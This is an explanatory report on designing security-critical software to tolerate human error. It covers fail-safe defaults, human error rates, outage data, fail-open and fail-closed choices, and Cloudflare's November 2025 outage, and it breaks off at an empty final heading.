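# Designing software to survive human error in security-critical systems

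## What the principle says and where it comes from

The resiliency principle is a rule for designing computer systems on the assumption that people will make mistakes. Programmers leave defects in code and administrators mistype settings. Training and review make such mistakes less common but don't eliminate them. The designer therefore tries to ensure that no single mistake causes unacceptable harm, by keeping the damage small and visible and leaving a way to repair it.

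The principle matters most in security-critical systems, where a failure can let someone see or do what they should not, or deny a service on which safety or money depends. A hospital's patient record system fits both descriptions, because it must keep strangers from reading the records while keeping them available to doctors.

The principle goes by several names. O'Reilly's *Fault Tolerance*, a chapter for security practitioners, gives nearly the same rule under that title: operate "with the assumption that systems, processes, and people will fail", and keep asking what happens when they do. CCSU's *Resilience Engineering*, course notes on a standard software engineering textbook, tells designers to assume that operators will err and to build barriers against it, either in the software or in the procedures around it. The closest official wording appears under "Protective Failure" in *Engineering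 Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). First, the failure of one element must not lead to an unacceptable loss, so that such a loss takes several independent malfunctions at once. Second, the failure must not set off further failures elsewhere. NIST also warns that measures to contain a failure can themselves degrade the system's performance, which is a kind of failure too.

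### One mistyped rule

Suppose a hospital keeps its patient records on a server, and a file of access rules determines who can open them. The administrator tries to block outside contractors with a rule that denies access to the group "contractors", but she types "contractor", without the s. No group has that name, so the rule applies to nobody and every contractor can read every record.

Engineers who work on dependable computing use separate words for the stages of this mishap. The *fault* is the defect itself, the missing letter in the file. When the server loads the file, it builds a table of permissions in which contractors count as allowed, and that wrong internal state is the *error*. The *failure* occurs when the server delivers the wrong service by giving a contractor a record he asks for. Months may pass between one stage and the next, and a designer can intervene before the error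 or before the failure. A program that compares group names with the staff directory before loading the rules would keep this fault from becoming an error. A second check, which opens a patient's file only to people assigned to that patient's ward, would keep the error from becoming a failure. Careful typing can only prevent the fault, while most of what the resiliency principle adds applies to the later stages.

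The administrator's typo was a *slip*, because her plan was right but she carried it out wrongly. Suppose she instead admits the group "staff", spelled correctly, believing that it excludes contractors when it includes them. She has then done what she planned, but the plan was wrong, which is a *mistake* in the technical sense. The psychologist James Reason defined error as "the failure of planned actions to achieve their desired goal", and *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* repeats his definition and the point that this can happen in two ways. *Current issues in patient safety in surgery* makes the same distinction, between choosing the wrong method of care and executing the right one poorly.

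The distinction is practical, because the two need different defences. The directory check catches the dropped letter. It can't catch "staff", which is a perfectly good group name. To catch that, someone has to see the result, for instance a list of the people who are about to gain access, and recognise a contractor on it. (Reason's "error" is the human act, which in the engineers' chain is a fault. And in everyday speech "mistake" covers slips as well.)

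A few more terms describe the harm a failure can do and how to limit it. A *safe state* is a condition that the system can enter and stay in without causing unacceptable harm. A part is *fail-safe* if it enters such a state by itself when it breaks. *Blast radius* is the share of users, data or machines that one fault can harm. In the case of the missing letter, that is every record in the hospital, but it would be only one ward's records if each ward had its own rule file. *Graceful degradation* means losing functions one by one, starting with the least important. A failing records server might switch off billing reports and bulk searches but still show nurses their patients' allergies.

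### From railway signals to access rules

Fail-safe design is older than computing. In the 1870s American railways began to install track circuits. A current runs through the rails of a section of line and holds a relay closed, which keeps the signal at clear. When a train enters the section, its wheels short the two rails, the current no longer reaches the relay, and the signal goes to danger. A flat battery or a cut wire has the same effect. Because the signal shows clear only on positive evidence that the line is free, the common faults all stop trains, and a stopped train is usually safe.

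Ross Anderson writes in *Secure Systems Development*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, that safety engineering is "not just about correct operation, but about correct failure too". He gives an industrial example of a two-pole switch that reverses a motor by swapping its connections to a battery. If only one pole moves, the battery shorts out and may start a fire. If the motor and battery trade places in the circuit, a half-moved switch shorts only the motor. The switch still sticks as often, but the failure is less dangerous.

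Saltzer and Schroeder brought the idea into computer security in 1975 with *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all ended with users gaining unauthorized access to data, and no complete method existed for building a large system without flaws. The paper therefore offered eight design principles to reduce the number and seriousness of flaws.

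The principle of *fail-safe defaults*, which Saltzer and Schroeder credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is to base access on permission instead of exclusion. If a hospital lets everyone read its records except the group "contractors", and the administrator types "contractor" by mistake, contractors can read the records. If the hospital instead lets nobody read them except the group "nurses", and the administrator types "nurse", no nurse can open a record, and someone reports the problem within minutes. A fault in a mechanism that grants access tends to refuse people, who complain, while a fault in one that excludes people tends to let them in, which Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out may go unnoticed in normal use.

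This is only a tendency, because a permission can also be too wide, as when the administrator admits "staff", and then nobody gets refused and nobody calls. Two of the other principles cover that case. *Least privilege* gives every user and program only the access that the job needs, and the first reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave for it was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. If the contractors' accounts work only on the building-maintenance server, an overly broad rule on the records server doesn't let them in. *Separation of privilege*, which they credited to R. Needham in 1973, requires two keys held by different people, so that no single accident or deception is enough. In the hospital, a second administrator would have to approve the new rule before the server loaded it. Saltzer and Schroeder thought of the principles as warnings rather than laws, so a design that violates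 one deserves a careful second look.

Ruohonen (2024) reviewed the literature on safe defaults in *SoK* and found extensive discussion from the late 1990s onward. The review also found that publications became more frequent from about the mid-2010s, partly because internet-connected household and industrial devices were insecure.

Those devices also expose a problem with the 1975 reasoning. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, argues that it rests on the unstated assumption that a system's purpose is to use information. If Alice asks for more data and the system refuses, she still has the data she had before, so no harm is done. With a machine under software control, losing access can cause harm. In 2016 a flood of hostile traffic cut heating controllers in the Finnish town of Lappeenranta off from the internet. The controllers rebooted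 to restore the connection, found none and rebooted again, and the loop eventually shut down the heating. Residents had a freezing week before someone disconnected the system by hand and put it behind a firewall. Massacci concludes that denying people control of a physical object may not be a safe state.

That seems right, and the hospital shows that the problem isn't confined to machinery. The system can refuse a contractor without harm, but a patient could die if it refuses a nurse who needs an allergy record at three in the morning. Whether a state is safe depends on who is asking and what they need, so a designer has to decide for each part of the system whether it should refuse access (fail closed) or grant it (fail open) when a check can't run. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) usefully illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's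 emergency exit, a single door that has to keep outsiders out and still let insiders leave in an emergency.

### Layers, repair and the official versions

Reason approached the problem by studying accidents. He contrasted a "person approach", which blames the person closest to the accident, with a "system approach", which expects errors "even in the best organizations", as *It is time to talk about people* quotes him. In his model of layered defences, which *Patient safety in dentistry* dates to 1990, the barriers are like slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and harm follows only when the holes line up. Some holes are *active failures*, the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the work, like the administrator's typo. Others are *latent*, like the lack of a program to check her group names, which did no harm until she left out a letter.

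The picture became very popular. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* reports that the safety expert Ronald Westrum once watched six conference speakers in a row show it. But it can make a design look safer than it is. Three barriers that each miss one bad rule in ten will together miss one in a thousand only if they fail independently. If all three consult the same staff directory and the directory is wrong, they all miss the same bad rule, and the real figure is nearer to the rate at which the directory is wrong. This is *common-cause failure*, the failure of supposedly separate parts for a shared reason. NIST therefore wants successive barriers to differ in kind, and warns that badly designed layers have hidden dangerous conditions from the people watching the system.

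Around 2002 David Patterson, Armando Fox and colleagues at Berkeley and Stanford shifted the emphasis to repair, under the name *recovery-oriented computing*. They treated hardware faults, software bugs and operator errors as facts to cope with, and put their effort into recovering faster. The arithmetic is simple. If a system runs for an average time F between failures and takes an average time R to repair, the share of time it is available is

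A = F / (F + R).

With F at 1,000 hours and R at 10, availability is 99.0 percent. Doubling F to 2,000 hours or halving R to 5 has exactly the same effect, raising availability to 99.5 percent, and making a system restart quickly is often far cheaper than making it fail half as often. But the formula only measures lost service. Fast repair works well for an outage but does little about a leak. The hospital's administrator can correct her rule in a minute, but the contractor has already read a patient's file.

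The versions of the principle that governments now use start from the threat of hostile intruders. *Cyber Resiliency Design Principles* (Bodeau and Graubart, 2017), written at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, sets out five strategic principles, including "assume compromised resources", and fourteen structural ones, including "contain and exclude behaviors". *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), the current revision of NIST's guide to the subject, defines cyber resiliency as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to adverse conditions, attacks and compromises. Its definition of a cyber-resilient system includes graceful degradation, meaning that the system keeps its essential functions going in a degraded state.

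In August 2025 NIST also added a control named "Design for Cyber Resiliency" (SA-24) to its main catalogue of security safeguards. It has little force so far. According to CSF Tools' *SA-24*, each organisation fills in its own goals, techniques and design principles, and none of the catalogue's baselines (the starting sets of safeguards for systems of low, moderate or high importance) includes the control.

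### What an attacker changes

A reliability engineer can often ignore a fault because it almost never causes harm. The usual method is to multiply the cost of a loss by its expected frequency. Anderson reproduces part of such a table for a bank. Theft by tellers costs $3,240 per incident and happens 200 times a year, for an annual loss of $648,000. A large fraud through SWIFT, the interbank transfer network, would cost $50 million but is expected only once in 200 years, for an average annual loss of $250,000. By this calculation, teller theft is the bigger problem. Anderson comments that figures for common losses are likely to be accurate, while the frequency of rare and very large ones is mostly guesswork.

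Better data would not fully solve the problem when there is an attacker, because the attacker partly decides how often the failure happens. Suppose the hospital's faulty rule matters only while a second server, which checks ward assignments, is down, and that this server is down for one hour a year, or about 0.01 percent of the time. A contractor who requests the records by mistake will almost certainly do so while the second server is running. An attacker who knows about both weaknesses can deliberately overload that server and open the records in the same minute, so the attack is almost certain to succeed and the 0.01 percent figure is irrelevant.

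The main limit on applying Reason's model to security is that attackers look for holes and line them up, while the holes in his model open and close at random. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that the model draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that when a protection is logically impossible to defeat directly, an attacker can still wait for an accidental hardware failure or search for an error in the implementation, and that nobody can reliably say how long this would take. Ross and colleagues describe well-resourced attackers who exploit human errors and systems already under strain, for example during a natural disaster. A log of who opened which file helps after an accident, but Saltzer and Schroeder cautioned that a clever intruder can undo the record.

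Bodeau and Graubart conclude that design principles from disciplines that don't assume such an adversary cannot suffice. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't imply that accidents and attacks need separate sets of defences. The missing letter is the same fault whoever finds it, and least privilege limits the damage either way. Anderson also observes that accidents expose systems to attack, and that attacks can degrade a system until it becomes dangerous. The designer of a security-critical system can no longer dismiss a fault because it is unlikely. She can still rank faults, but first by what each would give to a person who triggered it on purpose, and only then by how often it would happen by chance.

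## Listing the mistakes to expect

A designer who wants to rank faults needs a list of them and some idea of how many to expect. The number follows from simple arithmetic. If a person gets one action wrong with probability p, she gets it right with probability 1 − p. If her errors are independent of one another, n actions in a row all go right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error is

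P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose the hospital's administrators make 1,000 changes a year and get three in a thousand wrong, so p = 0.003. Then P, the chance of at least one error in the year, is about 95 percent. To bring P down to 5 percent, p would have to fall to about 0.00005, or one error in 19,500 changes. The administrators would have to become almost sixty times more accurate, which seems very unlikely to come from training. Even if a very good reviewer checked every change and caught nine errors in ten, P would still be 26 percent.

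Real errors aren't independent. They come in clusters because tiredness or a misleading manual affects many actions at once. An error-free year is therefore more likely than the formula gives, but the average is still three errors a year, so the years with errors have more of them. Software designed to handle one error at a time may have to handle three in one evening.

### Where the error rates come from

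Swain and Guttmann's 1980 work on nuclear power stations puts the chance of choosing the wrong control from a group of identical, labelled ones at 0.003. Their table, reproduced in Hanover College's lecture notes *PSY 330 Human Factors* (2000), also gives 0.01 for failing to notice that an item right in front of the operator has the wrong status, and 0.5 for turning a control the wrong way under stress when the design goes against what most people expect. An analyst using their method, THERP (technique for human error rate prediction), splits a job into small steps, looks up a probability for each, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the results.

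In principle, a human error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make one. *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data Loss* (2018), which applies these rates to data storage, puts the published values from spaceflight, air traffic control and nuclear power mostly between 0.001 and 0.1. For most safety-critical and business uses, the range is 0.001 to 0.01. At those rates, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 actions is between 63 percent and nearly 100 percent.

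A quicker method, HEART (human error assessment and reduction technique), dates from 1985. The analyst picks one of nine generic types of task, each with its own basic error rate, and then multiplies that rate for every "error-producing condition" that applies:

error probability = basic rate × product of [(E − 1) × A + 1].

Each condition multiplies the error rate by (E − 1) × A + 1, where E is the most that the condition can multiply the rate by, and A is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how much of the condition is present. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) gives E as about 17 for an unfamiliar task, 11 for time pressure, and up to 4 for distraction. Suppose an administrator is making an emergency repair to a server at night, the kind of work in which people type powerful commands, and her error rate is normally 0.003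 per action, a figure chosen for illustration. If A is 0.4 for time pressure, the factor is 10 × 0.4 + 1 = 5. If A is 0.5 for distraction, the factor is 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. Her error rate is then 0.0375, and the chance of at least one error in fifty actions is 85 percent, compared with 14 percent without the time pressure and distraction.

To check these numbers, Bell and Williams went through about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable error data. They left 32 of HEART's 38 conditions unchanged, in some cases only because nothing newer contradicted them. Williams invented HEART and his company paid for part of the review, so the review isn't an independent test. *Human Behaviour as an aspect of Cyber Security Assurance* (2016) proposes HEART for security work but warns that its scope may be too narrow, since a security assessment also has to cover the combined effect of many people doing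 many tasks.

A better test used a nuclear plant's training simulator. Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, asked nine teams of analysts to predict how often licensed operating crews would fail at set tasks in simulated accidents. ("HRA" is human reliability analysis, the term for methods like THERP.) The teams visited the plant and interviewed its trainers, but their predictions still disagreed significantly. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* reports that the highest and lowest predictions differed by a factor of roughly 10 to 30 for most tasks, and by about 1,000 for the easiest. The teams also tended to underestimate how often crews would fail at the hardest tasks.

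Only four crews took part, and fourteen in an earlier international study, so the simulator runs can't show which estimates were right for the easy tasks. When fourteen crews all succeed, the true failure rate could still lie anywhere within a range of three orders of magnitude. But most teams' estimates put the tasks in roughly the right order of difficulty. This suggests that a designer can use the rates to judge which of two tasks is more dangerous, and to conclude that a busy team will certainly make errors. The rates aren't precise enough to justify a claim that a particular error has a probability of 0.0004.

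In the simulator runs, crews misread or skipped steps even in clear procedures, but they could often catch and correct these slips soon afterwards. Wrong plans based on misjudging the state of the plant had more serious consequences.

### What outage records show

Records of real computer systems are consistent with the evidence from nuclear operators, though with large gaps. This comparison matters because editing settings files is very different work from turning labelled controls.

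In *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues gathered failure reports on cloud services, websites and online games. They sorted the outages that Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud reported in 2020 into seven classes by cause, including configuration errors, code bugs, overload, network trouble and side effects of maintenance. Configuration errors were the most common cause, and their lead was widest in outages that hit several regions at once. This makes sense because a wrong setting can spread to every region within a minute, while a broken machine is in only one building.

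The data has serious gaps, however. Talluri and colleagues had to leave out 122 events, or 45.69 percent, because the operator gave no cause. They also left out Amazon's cloud, because Amazon stated a cause for only 2.1 percent of its events. If companies explain their configuration errors more readily than their other failures, the ranking could be wrong. The timing of outages offers some indirect support. Current services fail more on weekdays than at weekends, and Talluri and colleagues suspect new software versions, since hardware runs all week. But heavier weekday use by office workers could also explain part of the pattern.

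*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's internal records of incidents between June 2020 and February 2024, in services such as the one that gives customers access to OpenAI's models. The analysis of causes covers only high-severity incidents with a detailed explanation, and two researchers labelled each one by hand. Infrastructure problems, such as worn-out processors, caused 27.2 percent of these incidents, configuration 24.5 percent, code bugs 21.5 percent, incorrect use by customers 14.1 percent, and errors in operation, such as using an expired credential, 12.7 percent.

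Plain misconfiguration (13.1 percent, part of the configuration class) and errors in operation account for about a quarter of the incidents. In one case, engineers doing maintenance set up far fewer copies of a model than the service needed, and its performance collapsed. Including programmers' bugs raises the share due to human error to 47 percent. Some of those bugs are in the code that handles errors, where a 2014 study of distributed systems had already found weaknesses. The figures come from one company, which withheld the number of incidents, and they count only one cause per incident even when several contributed.

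In a broader set of incidents from the same period, Chen and colleagues also found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in Microsoft's other services. The difference is partly because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and partly because a model can return a bad answer without an error message, which a monitor that counts error messages won't detect.

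A newer collection doesn't improve the estimate much. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) assembled public incident reports from five cloud-based systems to test how well language models diagnose failures. They discarded every report that lacked a cause or a fix, and they too excluded Amazon, which had published only 17 suitable reports. The collection is useful for studying how failures unfold, but it can't show how common each cause is, because the reports were selected for having explanations and companies still choose which outages to explain publicly.

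Elections are a useful comparison because the people who run the machines are often temporary staff who do the job once or twice a year. For *Bless his heart... he thought all we did was push a button*, Gomen, Karusala and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 US election officials and surveyed 45, reaching 50 people in 20 states. Of the 45 surveyed, 33 (73 percent) had seen preventable mistakes with election technology. One official described poll workers who thought they had closed the polls but had switched the machine off, because the two buttons were next to each other on the screen. The official had to retrieve the machine on election night and close the polls before anyone could read the results. Another official's registration system accepted a date of birth typed into the surname field.

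The sample is small and the participants volunteered, so officials with complaints may be over-represented. The question "have you ever seen a preventable mistake" also measures how many offices have seen mistakes, not how often they happen. Most of the officials didn't think such mistakes could change a final count, but they can still do serious harm. In Antrim County, Michigan, an erroneous count in 2020 fed conspiracy theories about the whole presidential election, and the expert who later investigated blamed human errors compounded by "insufficiently defensive software design".

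### Building the inventory

NASA requires an analysis of human error for every phase of a crewed mission, and *Guidance for Human Error Analysis (HEA)* (Null, Hobbs and colleagues, 2020) describes how to do one. A team lists the tasks and screens them for importance, because a mission involves thousands and nobody can analyse them all. It then breaks the important tasks into steps and asks what could go wrong at each step and what in the surroundings makes that likely. The team should include people who do the work and people who didn't design the system. It should also look at how people actually do the work, which may differ from the written procedure.

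This method needs only a small adaptation for software. The designer lists every *input* (data from outside or a setting that someone edits), every *command* a person or program can give, and every *credential* (a password or key that grants access). For each one, she asks what a single wrong value would do, who would notice and how quickly, and how far the damage could spread. A wrong value can be missing, zero, ten times too large, in the wrong unit, out of date, sent twice, or meant for someone else.

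Suppose a payment service handles 2 million card payments a day, averaging $40 each, for 20,000 shops. It runs in four regions, each with its own machines and a quarter of the shops. For every payment, the service gets a score from 0 to 100 from a separate program, the fraud check, and refuses the payment if the score is above a threshold of 80. Analysts keep the fraud check up to date by editing a file of rules, and all four regions load each new version within a minute. Support staff give refunds through a refund command. Every night the service uses a secret key to send its bank an order to pay the shops.

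Part of its inventory might look like this:

| Item | One wrong value | Who notices, and when | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud threshold | 8 instead of 80: the service refuses most honest customers | Shops, within minutes | Every shop |
| Fraud threshold | 800 instead of 80: the service never refuses anyone | Cardholders, when they read their statements weeks later | Every shop and cardholder |
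| Rules file | Empty or unreadable: the fraud check can't start | Monitors, within a minute or two | All four regions |
| Refund command | $5,000 instead of $50 | An accountant, the next morning | One payment |
| Refund command for a whole shop | Shop's number left blank: the command refunds every shop's customers | An accountant, the next morning | A day's payments, about $80 million |
| Payout key | Expired: the bank refuses the instructions | Shops, the next morning | Every shop's income for a day |
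| Payout key | Copied into a public file: a stranger can send instructions | Possibly nobody, until money is missing | The whole account at the bank |

The two threshold rows show why the table needs a separate column for who would notice. A missing zero and an extra zero are equally easy to type. The missing zero stops most of the business, so someone corrects it before lunch, but the extra zero causes no visible disruption. Suppose that one payment in a thousand is an attempted fraud, worth $100 on average, and that the fraud check normally stops nearly all of them. The extra zero then costs $200,000 a day, or $4.2 million after three weeks.

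The column should name a person or a monitor, not just say "someone would see it." Gomen and colleagues describe poll workers who were afraid to report their own mistakes, and one election office where wrong choices at check-in create duplicate records so often that staff search for duplicates every day. That daily search belongs in the column because it shows who looks for the mistake and how long it can last.

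Filling in the table also shows which defences would be too weak. A range check that accepts only thresholds from 0 to 100 rejects 800 but accepts 98, which is nearly as harmful. An analyst might choose 98 because she misunderstands the scores or, if she is dishonest, because it looks harmless. To catch 98, someone has to watch a result, such as the share of payments refused, and raise an alarm when it falls by half.

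The designer can then estimate how often she will need these defences. If the analysts make 40 edits to the rules on each of 250 working days, they make 10,000 edits a year, and at an error rate of 0.003 about 30 of them will be wrong. If an automatic check catches nine in ten, three faulty files a year still reach all four regions. That is often enough to justify a defence such as staged release, which sends each new file to a small share of the system first. The payout key may be expected to leak only once in twenty years, but a thief could use it to empty the account, so a leak still belongs near the top of the list.

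The inventory can't include mistakes that nobody imagined, so the payment service should add a row after every unexpected one, even if it did no damage. Null and colleagues also warn against treating the analysis as box-ticking, and they want it repeated as the design changes.

### The dispute over "human error"

Some safety researchers would object to the phrase "human error" in this report's title. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, among others, have argued for decades that it names a symptom. Investigators who stop at "the operator pressed the wrong button" have found the last event before the accident but learned little about why pressing it seemed right to a competent person at the time. The label also makes it easier for managers to retrain or dismiss the operator without changing the controls.

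Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this tradition to automated systems. They argue that we should generally assume the people who run a system act in good faith and make the best judgements they can with the information they have. They also argue that blaming accidents on a person's error or a broken part is too simple, because many accidents happen while everything works as intended.

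Most of this is right, and the people who calculate error rates have long accepted much of it. The second stated purpose of Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, the manual for THERP, is to help readers recognise "error-likely equipment design". Null and colleagues use the term "error trap" for circumstances that lead different people to make the same mistake, such as a plug that fits the wrong socket. They too say that the aim isn't to find fault with individuals.

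The objection changes the inventory for the payment service. The designer has to ask what makes a threshold of 800 easy to type, rather than blame a careless analyst. She may learn that an older version of the fraud check used scores from 0 to 1,000 and that the manual still shows them. Correcting the manual makes the error rarer for every analyst, including future hires. She also has to watch the analysts at work. If they always start from a copy of last week's file, last week's rules are a likelier wrong value than an empty file, and harder to spot.

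The inventory also needs to include failures in which nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the fraud team changes its scores to a scale of 0 to 1,000, announces the change and documents it correctly. The payments team keeps its threshold at 80, as its own documents specify. The service then refuses most honest customers. Each program meets its specification, so a list of individual slips would miss this failure. The designer can find it only by asking the same four questions about every assumption one team makes about another's work.

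The arithmetic is still necessary despite this objection. The p in the formula describes a task under certain conditions, not a person's carelessness. A better design lowers p, sometimes by a great deal, but rarely by a factor of sixty. Designers also make mistakes, such as putting those two buttons next to each other on the voting machine. If accidents come from the design rather than the operator, that is one more reason to build systems that survive design mistakes.

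### What a proof removes

Kroll and colleagues mention an old distinction between verification, which asks whether engineers built the system right, and validation, which asks whether they built the right system. Advocates of *formal verification* think that software engineers set too low a standard for verification when they expect faults and try to limit the damage. They would prove mathematically that the faults are absent.

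The method starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the program must always do. A mathematical account of the programming language gives each line of the program an exact meaning, and a proof then shows that the specification holds for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that someone tried. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) compares two almost identical short programs, one in OCaml and one in Haskell, that multiply together the whole numbers from 1 to n. Both would pass tests with small numbers. For n = 30, the Haskell program returns the correct 33-digit number, but the OCaml program returns a wrong 18-digit one, because its ordinary integers have a fixed size and wrap around when they overflow.

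There is good evidence that proofs catch faults that other methods miss. Bernardi and colleagues cite engineers at Amazon who used formal methods to find a fault in a database design that extensive reviews and testing had missed. They also quote a White House report that describes formal methods as a way to "eliminate, not just mitigate, entire bug classes". In the payment service, a proof could establish that no refund ever exceeds the original payment, whatever anyone types. This would be better than any monitor could do, because designers could remove the $5,000 refund on a $50 purchase from the inventory.

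Other rows would remain. If the specification applies a refund command with no shop number to every shop, a verified program will refund every shop. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a one-line command that deletes all of a user's files. The command does what its documentation describes, and a proof of its correctness wouldn't help someone who typed it in the wrong window. They also note that most verification deals with programs, although software also includes configuration files. Proving the fraud check correct doesn't show that 98 is a bad threshold or keep the payout key out of a public file. Engineers can catch some of these mistakes by having a program check every new rules file against stated conditions, for instance that it doesn't refuse more than a tenth of yesterday's payments, but people have to think of the conditions.

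Wrong specifications are harder to deal with because every later step can follow them correctly. In 2018 the British government disclosed that women in England had missed their final routine invitations to breast cancer screening, and estimated that this may have shortened the lives of between 135 and 270 of them. Bernardi and colleagues recount that the final report traced the problem to a mismatch between how the national specification expressed age and how the computer system defined it. A proof that the program followed its own definition would have succeeded without preventing the missed invitations.

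As of late 2026, AI systems write long proofs that are accepted by a proof checker, a program that verifies each step mechanically. This weakens the traditional complaint that proofs take too much time and skill. Nobody has to trust the AI system, because the checker would reject a faulty step. A payment company that could never have afforded a proof of its refund code may soon be able to get one cheaply, and it should then buy as many proofs as it can.

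But the checker compares the program only with its specification, not with what the company wanted. If an AI system also writes the specification by reading the existing program, the proof may show only that the program does what it already does, including what it does with a blank shop number. People who understand refunds still have to read the specification, and they will misread some lines of it. If it has 1,000 lines, they have 1,000 chances to make a mistake, so n is again 1,000.

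## Choosing what each part does when it fails

Some wrong values will get past every check into the running system and may break something that another part depends on, such as the fraud check used by the payment service. The dependent part can then refuse requests (failing closed) or let them through (failing open). It may also be able to carry on with the last version of the data known to be good (*fail stale*).

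If the designer doesn't choose in advance what a part does when it fails, its behaviour depends on how the code happens to be written. A program that crashes when a fraud score is missing refuses everyone. A program that substitutes zero for the missing score lets everyone through if zero means "no sign of fraud", and refuses everyone if a low score indicates fraud.

*Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (Hochstein, 2026) treats the choice as a trade-off between keeping unauthorized users out (security) and letting legitimate users in (availability). After reading many companies' accounts of their outages, Hochstein expects security systems to keep blocking legitimate users for as long as people run software.

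### A rule for failing open

A system should fail open only if

p × H < C,

where p is the chance that the missing check would have stopped some harm, H is the size of that harm, and C is the cost of refusing service.

For the payment service's fraud check, p is 0.001 and H is $100, so each unchecked payment costs 10 cents on average. If the service earns a fee of 1 percent, refusing an average payment of $40 costs it 40 cents, so failing open is cheaper. Over an hour, with about 83,000 payments, letting everything through costs about $8,300, while refusing everything costs about $33,000 in fees, not counting the shops' lost sales. Failing closed would become cheaper if attempted fraud rose above four payments in a thousand.

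Both sides of the comparison have to include everyone's losses. If cardholders bear the losses from fraud while the company keeps the fee, failing open will look attractive to the company at almost any value of p.

Now suppose a thief with 50,000 stolen card numbers discovers that a payment with a malformed address crashes the fraud check. He sends one, and in the hour before anyone repairs the check, he charges $500 to each card, or $25 million in all. More than a third of that hour's payments are fraudulent, and the average unchecked payment costs about $188. By the same rule, the service should now refuse payments when the check is down.

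In the rule, p is the chance of harm *while the check is down*. That chance stays at its everyday level if a worn-out disk stopped the check, but it rises if an attacker did, because he will have stolen cards ready to use. So before using the everyday figure, the designer has to ask whether an outsider could cause this failure and profit from what the system does next.

Failing closed also lets an attacker stop all payments by disabling the check. A thief wouldn't profit from that, but a blackmailer might. The designer can reduce both fraud and lost sales by choosing separately for each kind of payment whether to fail open or closed. While the check is down, the service could accept payments under $50 on cards that the same shop has charged before, and refuse the rest. A thief with a list of stolen card numbers can rarely meet both conditions.

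Failing stale is often better than either. If the new rules file is unreadable and yesterday's rules still catch 98 percent of fraud, keeping them cuts the average loss from 10 cents a payment to 0.2 cents, and the service refuses no more honest customers than it did yesterday. This works only when the fault is in the new data and the service detects it. The malformed address would crash the fraud check whichever rules it had loaded, and a file that is readable but wrong, like the one with a threshold of 98, would never trigger the fallback.

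### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out hostile traffic. On 18 November 2025 it had its worst outage since 2019, and most of its core traffic stopped flowing. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

The part that failed first does a job much like the fraud check's. It scores each request on how likely it is to come from a person rather than an automated program (a *bot*), and website owners can use the score to block bots. A machine-learning model calculates the score from a list of traits called the feature file. Bots change their tactics quickly, so a database query produced a new feature file every five minutes, and Cloudflare's systems sent it to every machine in the network.

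At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the database's permissions to control access more finely. Users could now see the details of some underlying tables they could already use. But the query behind the feature file selected columns by table name without specifying a database. This had never mattered, because only one database had been visible. Now the query also returned the columns from a second database, and the number of rows more than doubled.

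The program that read the file set aside memory for at most 200 traits, well above the 60 or so that the model used. The new file had more than 200. The code detected this and returned an error, but the programmer had written the next step as if an error were impossible. In Rust, the programming language of Cloudflare's newer software, that shortcut stops the program when an error occurs. At 11:28, visitors to customers' websites began to see error pages.

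Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which didn't crash but gave every request a score of zero. Site owners who used the scores to block bots then turned away many real visitors, while those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. For the sites that blocked bots, the older version failed closed without producing an error.

The crash also disabled Cloudflare's data store and its login service for companies, which had nothing to do with bots but ran through the same core software. So many requests failed that the tools recording debugging details used up processor time and slowed the remaining traffic.

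Engineers took a long time to find the cause because the failure looked like an attack. They were updating the database a few machines at a time, so every five minutes the query could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the whole network recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, happened to go down at the same time, which strengthened the suspicion. At 13:05 engineers reduced the damage by routing the data store and the login service around the failing software. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files, and by 14:30 they had put an old file back on every machine. The last services recovered at 17:06.

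Three hours after the first errors, the engineers in effect made the network fail stale by hand. A program that kept its previous file whenever it couldn't accept a new one would have done the same immediately, with data a few minutes old. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan published a month later, identifies two places where a better default would probably have spared every customer. The program could have used a set of tested default values when it couldn't read the file. If the bot module still failed, the core software could have passed the traffic on with an acceptable guess at its score. The second default fails open, and the rule supports that choice because a few hours of unwelcome bots would have hurt some websites, while the error pages made a large part of the web unusable.

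The login service, by contrast, failed closed for new logins and relied on earlier checks for people it had recently verified. Cloudflare reported that people who tried to log in during the outage got an error page and none of them reached the application behind it, while those who had already logged in could keep working. This behavior seems right for a service that guards other companies' internal systems.

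### The order Cloudflare adopted

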